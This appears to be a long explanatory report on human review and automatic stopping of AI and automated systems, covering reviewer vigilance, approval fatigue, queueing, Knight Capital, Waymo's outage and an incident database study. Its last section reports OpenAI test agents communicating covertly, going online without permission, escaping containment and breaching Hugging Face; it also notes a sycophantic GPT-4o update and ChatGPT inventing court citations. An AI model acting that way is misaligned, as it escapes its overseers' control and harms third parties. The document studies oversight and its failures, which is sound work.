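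Epping and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to systematic biases in how people weigh evidence and respond, rather than to tiredness. These biases push people towards "no" when "no" is usually right. A second opinion therefore gives less protection than it seems to. In the 10% condition, a majority vote of seven students missed more of the cancerous cells than a single student did, because each voter was slightly more likely to be wrong than right about them. An organisation that responds to rare errors by requiring more signatures may run into the same problem.

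With the improved model in the flagging example, only 3% of flags were real, well below the lowest rate in the experiment. Such a model would send out fewer errors in total, but its reviewers would probably catch a smaller fraction of them.

#### Approving the work of agents

AI agents add another difficulty, which developers call approval fatigue. After a long run of harmless requests, people approve the next one without reading it. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But these users are in much the same position as the students looking for rare cells, because they seldom come across a request they would refuse.

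Experienced users tend to approve fewer individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users auto-approved Claude Code's actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for the most experienced users. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from reviewing each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed, which can be a sensible use of attention but lets actions take effect before anyone has checked them.

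Human reviewers tend to catch errors only when something looks wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people were given Python programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed its checks, and sometimes contained a defect that the checks did not reveal. Participants readily found the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem or misread the evidence when they had it. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another said that an invented citation had "snapped me out of it".

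Professional developers rely on similar signals. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers restricted the agent before it started, planned the task with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. Reviewing was hard because they had to understand code they had not written. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, but the silent defects in the programming experiment were designed to pass such tests.

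Many organisations nonetheless rely heavily on human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. At 10,000 cases a day and six minutes per review, that difference amounts to 96 hours of work a day, which a buyer could not have predicted from the accuracy figures alone.

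### How long an output waits

At six minutes each, the 650 flags take 65 hours to review, slightly more than eight people can do in an eight-hour day. Adding a ninth reviewer gives the team enough capacity, but outputs still have to wait for review because flags arrive at irregular intervals.

Suppose flags reach one reviewer at random, at an average of λ an hour, and the reviewer clears an average of μ an hour, with some cases taking much longer than others. In the standard queueing model, which assumes that the time per case follows an exponential distribution, the long-run average wait in hours before the reviewer opens a case is

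average wait = (λ/μ) / (μ − λ).

A reviewer who needs six minutes per case clears 10 an hour.

| Flags arriving per hour | Average wait | One flag in twenty waits longer than |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 minutes | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| 9 | 54 minutes | 2 hours 53 minutes |
| 9.5 | 1 hour 54 minutes | 5 hours 53 minutes |

At 9 flags an hour the reviewer is idle a tenth of the time, but adding half a flag an hour more than doubles the wait. At 10 an hour the queue keeps growing. The right-hand column matters most for the timing condition, which has to hold in the slow cases too. A three-hour wait is harmless for a letter that goes out the next morning, but a customer in a live chat would have left long before then.

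These figures depend on how much review times vary. If every case took exactly six minutes, the average waits would be half as long. Sharing a queue shortens waits even more. When nine reviewers each receive their own 9 flags an hour, the average wait is 54 minutes. If the same nine reviewers take cases from one shared queue, the average drops to about five minutes, because no flag waits behind a difficult case while another reviewer is idle.

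The other way to shorten a queue is to spend less time on each case. If a single reviewer received 9 flags an hour and spent three minutes on each, a flag would wait only two and a half minutes for review on average. The queueing model does not estimate how many errors the reviewer would still notice at that speed.

### Review in name only

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, citing internal company documents, that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software checked claims against a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for each diagnosis. It sent mismatches to doctors, who could sign off denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna replied that the process covered simple, low-cost items, ran only after patients had received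 treatment, and helped doctors get paid faster.

At 1.2 seconds each, one person could clear the 650 flags in 13 minutes. The doctors had the training to recognise a wrong denial and the formal power to reverse it, but they spent too little time on each case to use either. The software was a matching rule, much simpler than a language model, but reviewing a language model's outputs this quickly would have the same problem.

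In *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in a New York federal court, a lawyer for an injured airline passenger used ChatGPT for legal research, and it invented several court decisions. A colleague had time to read the decisions cited in the filing but signed it without doing so. Two weeks later, the airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find the decisions. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The judge accepted that lawyers may use AI tools but pointed out that court rules already make them responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

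The two lawyers had access to a legal database and a duty to check the half-dozen citations, which would have taken minutes. The error came to light only because an opponent had a reason to check. The problem has continued despite the publicity. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, had recorded several hundred by the end of 2025. Many involve people representing themselves, who have no colleague to sign their filings, but lawyers also appear regularly.

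The two cases call for different remedies. More time per claim would have given Cigna's doctors a chance to find errors. The New York lawyers needed a procedure that made someone open each cited decision before signing.

### Whether to require review at all

Green thinks that responding to failures like these with stricter rules about human review can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents on government algorithms, written before the EU's AI Act required human oversight of high-risk systems. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. An agency can satisfy the first kind by having someone rubber-stamp the result. The other two kinds require oversight that, on Green's reading of the research, people mostly cannot provide.

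Green also objects that the promise of review makes a flawed system look acceptable. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing if they used their own discretion. Green finds the reasoning circular. Consulting the score is pointless if it may not change any sentence, and if it may, the court's worries about its accuracy remain. The promise also shifts blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators, although the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

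Green is sceptical of guidance that treats frequent overrides as a sign of genuine review, and the experiments support that scepticism. Participants in the used-car study overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases, but more than two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Green describes a similar pattern among US judges, who often override a tool's recommendation to release a defendant.

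His argument is strongest for predictions. Nobody can look up whether a defendant will be arrested next year, so a reviewer who disagrees with a risk score can only offer another guess. But a reviewer can check a source in minutes to find out whether a regulation has been repealed or a court case invented. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that people rely on AI more appropriately when they can verify its claims independently. Review therefore has more potential to catch confident false outputs like these than the older experiments imply, as long as the reviewer checks the source.

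#### Changes that researchers have tested

The proposal with the most direct evidence is to ask reviewers for their own judgement before they see the machine's. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a second study by Green and Chen from 2019, compared six ways of presenting a risk score to 1,156 people judging defendants and 732 judging loan applicants. Judging first and then revising gave the best results in both groups, closing 60% of the gap between unaided people and the tool for defendants and 82% for loans. Simply showing the score closed 46% and 68%. Judging first also greatly reduced the racial disparity in how participants used the score. But these participants still did worse than the tool alone, and people could not reliably tell when the tool was wrong in any of the six conditions.

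In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021), participants did not anchor on the tool's predictions, which casts some doubt on the usual explanation for the benefit of judging first, that an early look at the machine's answer anchors people to it. Practice may account for part of the benefit. In Green and Chen's study, people who judged first were already more accurate before they saw the score for a given case, probably because they had learned from the scores on earlier ones. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) favours separating the judgements further, so that the person never sees the AI's answer and a rule combines the two afterwards. In either version, the clerk at the benefits office would look up the rule on inheritances without first reading the assistant's draft. That takes longer than reading the draft, so the office would need more staff or have to review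 fewer letters.

A field experiment supports the use of planted test cases. Epping and colleagues worked with DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests. Of the images that needed labels, 20% showed cancerous cells. Workers also labeled images with known answers, mixed in with the others, and learned after each one whether they had been right. When the researchers raised the share of known images showing cancerous cells from 20% to 50%, workers missed fewer cancerous cells in the images that needed labels. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses, as did statistically correcting the combined answers.

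However, feedback can make predictions worse. In Green and Chen's second study, participants who were told the outcome after each prediction did worse than those in any other condition that included the tool. After learning whether defendants had reoffended, they began to give estimates close to 0% or 100%. Feedback may work better when each case has a definite answer, such as whether a cell is cancerous. If a defendant with an estimated 30% risk reoffends, that doesn't show the estimate was wrong. Whether a regulation is in force does have a definite answer, so planted errors should suit that kind of check.

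Explanations have a weaker record. In the used-car study, they raised accuracy by about three percentage points because people accepted more of the advice and most of it was right. They did not make people measurably better at rejecting wrong advice.

#### Caseload and the power to refuse

None of these experiments varied how many cases a reviewer handled, so the argument for smaller caseloads rests on the queueing arithmetic and on what reviewers report. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave domain experts 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to focus on borderline marks, or on the kinds of answer the AI was likely to misjudge.

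The same study draws on a list of four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, control over one's own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. Cigna's doctors lacked the knowledge because they did not open the files. The New York lawyers met the other conditions but apparently lacked the motivation. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Both works argue that reviewers need real authority to refuse, but neither tests whether reviewers with that authority catch more errors.

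Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is appropriate and present evidence that the planned human review works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification. This would be slow, but it would at least require someone to measure the catch rate. The benefits office could do so by planting errors, such as repealed regulations, among the drafts. If its clerks caught 14 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 86%. If they caught 70 out of 100, the range would narrow to between 60% and 78%. The office would have to remove every planted error before the letters went out.

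## Automatic limits that act before a person can

A reviewer who needs six minutes per case cannot oversee software that acts a thousand times a second. A circuit breaker automatically stops such a system when it crosses a set limit, and a person then decides only whether it may resume. Because the system has already stopped, a slow decision prolongs the loss of service instead of allowing further harm. People set the limit in advance, so they still decide how much is too much.

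Automatic limits work only if the harm shows up in what they measure and the system is safe once stopped. Stock trading, where such limits have the longest record, mostly meets both conditions.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, flooded the market with orders its customers had not placed. It lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the fault to code Knight had stopped using in 2003.

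Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The old code, called Power Peg, relied on a counter to stop it once the customer's order was complete. Knight moved that counter in 2005 and did not retest the code. In late July 2012 it installed new software to replace Power Peg, using the same activation flag. A technician failed to install the software on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On that server the flag still started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when the customer's order was complete.

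| Time (US Eastern) | What the systems did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| From about 8:01 a.m. | Sent staff 97 automatic emails before the market opened, citing the error "Power Peg disabled" | Did not act on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |
| 9:30 a.m., market opens | The eighth server began sending orders without limit | Senior staff saw large positions building up in an internal account |
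| Over about 45 minutes | Turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades | Looked for the cause while the router stayed connected, and removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which spread the fault to them |
| End of the 45 minutes | Held unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold | Stopped the orders |

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. After the opening, senior staff noticed the growing positions straight away. The main delay came next, because Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so the technicians tried to diagnose it first.

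An automatic limit could have stopped the orders before anyone worked out what was wrong. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but the limit was not connected to the router. If the positions had grown to their final size at a steady pace, the account would have passed its limit within the first second, or in about eight seconds at a tenth of that pace. Knight's main risk monitor relied on someone watching it, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. One trading group had a rule that shut down certain strategies when they lost too much, but the rule did not cover the router.

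### Limits on orders, firms and whole markets

The law already required Knight to have such a limit. The SEC's market access rule, which took effect in July 2011, requires brokers to stop an order from reaching the market if it would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold, or if its price, size or resemblance to earlier orders suggests an error. The SEC also faulted Knight because several of its systems checked orders entering the router, but none adequately checked the orders coming out. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

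European Union rules in force since 2018 go further, requiring a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency. Its monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem. Its system must also switch a strategy off after a set number of repeated executions and keep it off until a designated employee turns it on again. The cancel function cannot reverse trades that have already gone through. At Knight, each minute of delay in using it would have cost about $10 million on average.

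Exchanges apply similar rules to whole markets. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m., and again if the fall reaches 13% before then. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. Single shares have their own limits. The price of most large companies' shares may not move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

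Whether halts calm a market is disputed. The 7% rule stopped US trading on four days in March 2020, and the fall did not reach 13% on any of them. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had probably reduced volatility without causing harm. But the exchanges were judging their own mechanism, and nobody can observe how those four days would have gone without it.

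China's experience was much worse. Its rule, introduced in January 2016, paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. Both limits tripped on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator then suspended the rule. A common explanation is the magnet effect, which the financial economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modelled in 1994. As prices approach a limit, investors sell immediately because they fear being unable to sell later, and their selling pushes prices closer to the limit. China's two limits were only two percentage points apart, so little further selling was needed to close the market once trading resumed.

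This problem applies only partly to AI. A language model does not usually produce more errors because a limit is near, but a customer who sees a shared allowance running out has a reason to use it up quickly.

### Caps, staged release and automatic reversion

The simplest equivalents for AI systems are caps on how much an agent may spend, how many actions it may take per minute, and how many it may take in total. They put a ceiling on the damage an agent can do before anyone responds:

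greatest damage = actions allowed per minute × minutes until a person responds × greatest damage per action.

If an agent is limited to changing 30 customer records a minute and the person on call takes ten minutes to respond, at most 300 records will need repair. The size of each action matters as much as the rate and the response time. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so with one command, which any cap on the rate or number of actions would have allowed. Preventing it would have required a limit on the size of a single action, like the market access rule's check on each order.

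Knight's failures suggest two further requirements for the cap. It should apply to the total across all of an organisation's agents, because ten agents can each stay within a limit and still exceed it together. It should also be enforced between the agent and the tool it uses, at the last point before an action takes effect, because a check on the agent's instructions would miss a fault that arises inside the agent, as Knight's did.

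In a staged release, the operator gives a new version of a model to a small share of users first and extends it to others only if measurements stay normal. If they do not, a rule automatically returns the first users to the earlier version. Staging helps only if those users use the faulty part of the new version. Knight installed its new software on a few servers at a time over several days, but the trading programme that would use it began only on 1 August, so the early stages could not reveal the error.

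Suppose the benefits office runs a live-chat assistant that gives 10,000 answers a day. Each answer goes out immediately, and a source check runs a few seconds later. About 2% of the present version's answers fail the check. The office could release a new version as follows:

1. Set the limit in advance at 20 failed answers in a block of 500, and store it where neither the model nor the team releasing it can change it.
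2. Send 5% of conversations to the new version and the rest to the present one.
3. Count the new version's failures in consecutive blocks of 500 answers.
4. **Trigger:** the twentieth failure in a block, or ten minutes without results from the source check.
5. **Action:** move all conversations to the present version at once, keep the records, and alert the official on call. Nobody has to approve this step.
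6. **Condition for restart:** an official who did not work on the new version reads the failed answers, identifies the cause and confirms that a corrected version passes on the same questions. The release then resumes at 5%. It never resumes on a timer.
7. After two weeks without a trigger, raise the share to 25%, and later to 100%, with the same limit in force.

The second trigger halts the system if the measurement stops arriving, so it covers a failure like that of Knight's risk monitor.

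### False stops and late stops

Lowering the limit stops a bad version sooner but makes it more likely that a good version is stopped by chance. If failures occur independently, the binomial distribution gives both effects. The table assumes the new version handles all 10,000 answers a day, or 20 blocks a day.

| Failures that trigger a stop | False stops if 2% of answers still fail | Chance of a stop within one block if 5% fail | Average number of failed answers sent before that stop |
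|---|---|---|---|
| 15 in 500 | 1.6 a day | 99% | 15 |
| 20 in 500 | One every 16 days | 87% | 23 |
| 25 in 500 | One every 3.7 years | 53% | 44 |

With the lowest limit, a false stop merely returns users to a version that already works, but an official must investigate every stop. Someone who investigates eleven false stops a week will probably start approving restarts without reading the answers, just as users of coding agents approve permission requests. The middle limit allows about eight more failed answers per real fault than the lowest, but it avoids nearly all of the false stops.

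Smaller faults take much longer to find. If the failure rate rises from 2% to only 3%, the middle limit trips in about one block in eight, so the average delay is about ten hours at full volume. During the first stage, when the new version gives only 500 answers a day, the average delay is about eight days.

Evidence accumulates slowly in a small release, and when the measurement is immediate, a small release does not reduce the number of failed answers needed to trip the limit. It helps when harm is discovered late. Suppose the source check misses a fault that affects 5% of answers, and the first complaints arrive after a week. By then the assistant would have given 3,500 faulty answers at full release, compared with 175 in a release limited to 5% of conversations.

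### Harm outside the measurement

An automatic rule responds only to what it measures. In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. After the full release, the updated model flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew the update within days. User approval was a poor measure of this fault because flattery tends to raise approval.

A rule that compares each week with the one before can miss slow drift. If the assistant's failure rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point a week, no single week looks unusual, but the rate climbs from 2% to 5% in 30 weeks. Comparing each week with a fixed starting point would catch this, although the office would have to update it whenever the questions people ask change for ordinary reasons.

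Plausible false statements are even harder to detect. If one passes the source check, as the repealed regulation might, it would not trigger any other automatic limit, because it does not raise the cost, the number of actions or the rate of error messages. Random checks by people can find these errors, but only at the speed of human review.

Organisations also tend to write rules to prevent a repeat of their last accident. In October 2011, ten months before its large loss, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live prices. Knight changed that system's controls and added an item to a checklist but, according to the SEC, did not broadly consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

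### When stopped cars wait for a person

It is usually safe for a trading system to stop sending orders, but it is not always safe for a car to stop. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car waits and asks a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

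Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a more detailed account. Its systems detected the first dark signals as early as noon, and its cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to rise far above their usual volume, and answers took longer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park cars or return them to depots. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area, and the fleet recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some of these stops happened away from dark signals, because heavy traffic also delayed cars. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car.

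SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals. In its summary of a March 2026 city hearing, it also reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. Cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

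Waiting was reasonable for each car by itself, because a single taxi paused at a confusing junction causes little trouble and a worker normally answers quickly. The trouble arose because hundreds of cars met the same problem at once. Suppose ten workers can each clear two requests a minute, or 1,200 an hour between them. They can easily handle 800 cars that each send one request an hour, but if a blackout raises that to three, requests arrive twice as fast as the workers can answer them. Waymo has not disclosed its real staffing, and according to SFCTA it declined to give the ratio of remote workers to cars at the hearing. The usual queueing formulas assume that requests arrive independently, so they badly underestimate the wait when one event affects many cars.

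Waiting cars also cause more stops. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote workers handle each car as a separate case. The backlog also delayed phone calls. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times and spent as long as 53 minutes on hold. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car that has lost its connection cannot receive an answer however many people are on duty.

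Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. The timing supports that view, since nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. A rule triggered by queue length could have acted much sooner. Waymo has since added an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals.

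Waymo has also changed when its cars request remote assistance. It can now alert the whole fleet that an area has lost power, so that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", as a company director told Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. This should prevent most of the backlog, but it removes a human check when traffic is least predictable. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often remote workers had stopped a car from making a dangerous move. Waymo has not published that figure, and it told the commission that only an expert review of each stop could show for certain whether a car had needed the help.

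### California's response times

California had begun to regulate these delays before the power cut, through a law passed in 2024 that took effect on 1 July 2026. The law, as set out in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024), requires companies that run driverless cars to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, both on a dedicated telephone line and through a voice device in each car. The person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs or let the official move it. Officials can also order cars to leave or avoid an area, and the company has two minutes to pass that instruction to its fleet.

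California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted detailed rules on 28 April 2026. The department may restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars enter a closed area, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It can also limit the size of a fleet, which would cap the number of cars that can stop at once. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires permit applicants to explain how a car will come to a controlled stop if its driving system fails. The explanation must cover moving the car a safe distance from traffic lanes, to the extent practicable, which comes closer to a true safe state than stopping in the road.

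A 30-second limit would have made a large difference to the dispatcher who waited 53 minutes. But the law doesn't limit how long a company can take to answer requests from its own cars, and the queue for those requests was the first to fail in December. The two-minute limit covers only sending the instruction, so a car stuck behind other stationary cars may take far longer to leave.

Three days after the law took effect, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in gridlock after San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks, and several ran out of charge, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). A company could answer every emergency call within 30 seconds and its cars could still block the streets. A few weeks later, the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked the state for new standards, KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls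 on State* reports. Koopman had already argued for a stricter test in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). He wants regulators to demand some proof that a company's cars would cope with an earthquake, when many more of them might stop at once and the roads would be needed most.

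## From alarm to decision to stop

Knight Capital and Waymo each had a working switch but were slow to decide to use it.

### Why people leave a working switch alone

Sometimes nobody recognises the hazard. In 2014, control-room alarms at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, signalled high pressure. Perez recounts that staff blamed a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes. The cause was a toxic chemical, whose release killed four workers.

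Sometimes the person who sees the danger has no authority to act, or isn't sure whether they do. Since 2017, California has required oil refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. Few organisations that use AI have such clear rules.

Stopping can also seem not worth the disruption. Pilots have clear authority to abandon a landing and go around, and must do so if their approach is unstable, but only about 3% of unstable approaches end that way, according to a study that Perez cites. A likely reason is that going around takes extra time and fuel, and the pilot expects to land safely anyway.

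Riders who passed a man trapped on an escalator in Somerville in February 2026 could have pressed the stop button without anyone's permission. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on without pressing it, and the first call for help came after about twenty minutes. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the button. In July, the same escalator trapped a second person, and someone stopped it within about two minutes. News of the man's death may have done as much as the campaign, and one quick response proves little. Still, the equipment was the same, so the difference lay in what people knew or felt entitled to do.

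Perez analyses any stop by asking four questions, which few AI laws fully address. The table applies these questions to the escalator and to the benefits office's chat assistant.

| Question | Station escalator | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What can people stop? | The whole machine, at once and usually safely | The chat page, but not the effects of answers it has already given |
| Who may stop it? | Anyone present | Perhaps one manager, who may be on leave |
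| On what evidence? | A person is visibly trapped | No agreed number of wrong answers, unless the office has set one |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Any bystander's | Mainly that of staff, since a claimant can only complain |

The escalator is designed so that the person who sees the danger also has the authority to stop it and a button to do so. With AI systems, these are often split among different people. Perez points out that whoever has the legal authority to halt a system may lack the technical means, whoever sees the danger first may have neither, and the company that profits from the system may have little reason to interrupt it.

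### What stopped harmful AI systems, and what was missing

Perez's study began with the 1,480 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of May 2026, which dated from 2003 onwards. Perez used 80 of them to develop a classification scheme, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. For each incident, each model read a summary and up to eight reports, then judged whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop had been feasible. Where the models disagreed, Perez decided the case personally or applied fixed rules. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213.

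Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these, or 80%. In the other 241, the stop came from:

- a private organisation, such as a developer withdrawing its product (76)
- a government agency (58)
- a court (41)
- a platform or cloud provider (34)
- a technical cut-off inside the system (32).

The built-in device that the term "kill switch" suggests was therefore the rarest of the five, at 13% of stops.

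In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system using a means or legal power that already existed. In the other 632, Perez found that a stop was possible in principle but something it needed was missing. The missing element depended on the kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | Legal or institutional authority missing | Technical means missing | Share lacking authority |
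|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

COMPAS, the risk score that Wisconsin judges may consult, is Perez's example of missing authority. Critics documented its errors for years, but no institution had the job of suspending it. A fatal Tesla crash in 2016 is an example of missing technology. The car's Autopilot did not distinguish a white trailer from the bright sky, and nothing available at the time could have detected the danger and stopped the car. Of the 51 cases that lacked the technical means, 18 involved chatbots, mostly in connection with self-harm or bad medical advice.

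For AI agents and other highly autonomous systems, the technical means were missing in 30 of 35 cases. Yet people stopped such systems in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for simpler ones. Perez cannot tell whether this is because people are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous.

#### How far to trust the figures

The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. They often disagreed when an operator could have shut down its own system but had no duty to do so. In 273 of the 972 incidents, one model classified a stop as available and the other classified the authority to require one as missing. When no other rule settled the matter, Perez counted the stop as available, so the figure of 340 unused stops may be too high.

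Agreement between the models does not guarantee a correct classification either. Perez re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed the classification in five. The definition of a stop is also hard to apply consistently. The study counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian, but not a shopping mall's decision to take its security robots out of service within days of one hitting a child.

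A more serious weakness is that the finding about missing authority depends heavily on one classification rule. The rule counts deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap, on the grounds that the main thing missing is a duty to remove them. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases of missing authority. If those 249 were counted as technical gaps, the share lacking authority would fall from 80% to 41%. Perez accepts that a reader who gives more weight to the difficulty of screening such content would classify many of these cases as technical.

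The finding that 80% of incidents had no stop is more reliable. The share was 83% among the 677 incidents that both models classified identically, though the database still misses most stops that prevented harm.

### Alerts and decisions at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff received an alarm while testing models internally, investigated it and decided not to stop. The company had not deployed the models, which had fewer safeguards than its public products. Operators of deployed systems face the same kind of decision, but few have published such a detailed record of one. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

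| Date in 2026 | Warning or event | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees agents communicating and going online without permission | The tests continue |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff trace it to the agents | Staff decide that the test does not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage of an internal service | OpenAI opens a security incident, makes repairs and then resumes the tests |
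| 8–13 July | The agents get out again and breach Hugging Face | OpenAI does not know about the breach |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face, which has stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, makes it public | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected its own data |
| 19 July | A second alert reports unusual activity in OpenAI's systems | OpenAI investigates and begins stopping the tests |
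| 20–21 July | Evidence links OpenAI's agents to the breach | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and the public |

The June alert came 14 days before the agents first ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and 22 days before OpenAI began stopping the tests. That was early enough to prevent the breach. The on-call staff found the right source but misjudged how serious the problem was. They could not know what would follow, and Axios quotes OpenAI's admission that the early signals look clearer "with the benefit of hindsight".

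According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know that the agents had improvised a way to communicate, although another team had seen signs of it in May. They fixed the faults they knew about and let the tests resume before OpenAI understood what had gone wrong. Within days the agents had found another way out.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a real problem

OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm is the last step of a longer procedure, which the company described in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026):

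1. Automated monitors examine what the models are doing and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated checks.
2. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up concerning activity.
3. If the activity looks like a violation of a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. Unless those teams can conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the activity.

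If everyone keeps to these times, a pause follows within about an hour of detection. More importantly, to avoid a pause, staff now need proof that nothing is wrong, whereas in June they looked for a reason to stop and found none that convinced them. On 27 June they had already established that the agents' activity was real, so they could not have dismissed the alert as false. If the alert had ranked as a critical violation, the new procedure would have required a pause.

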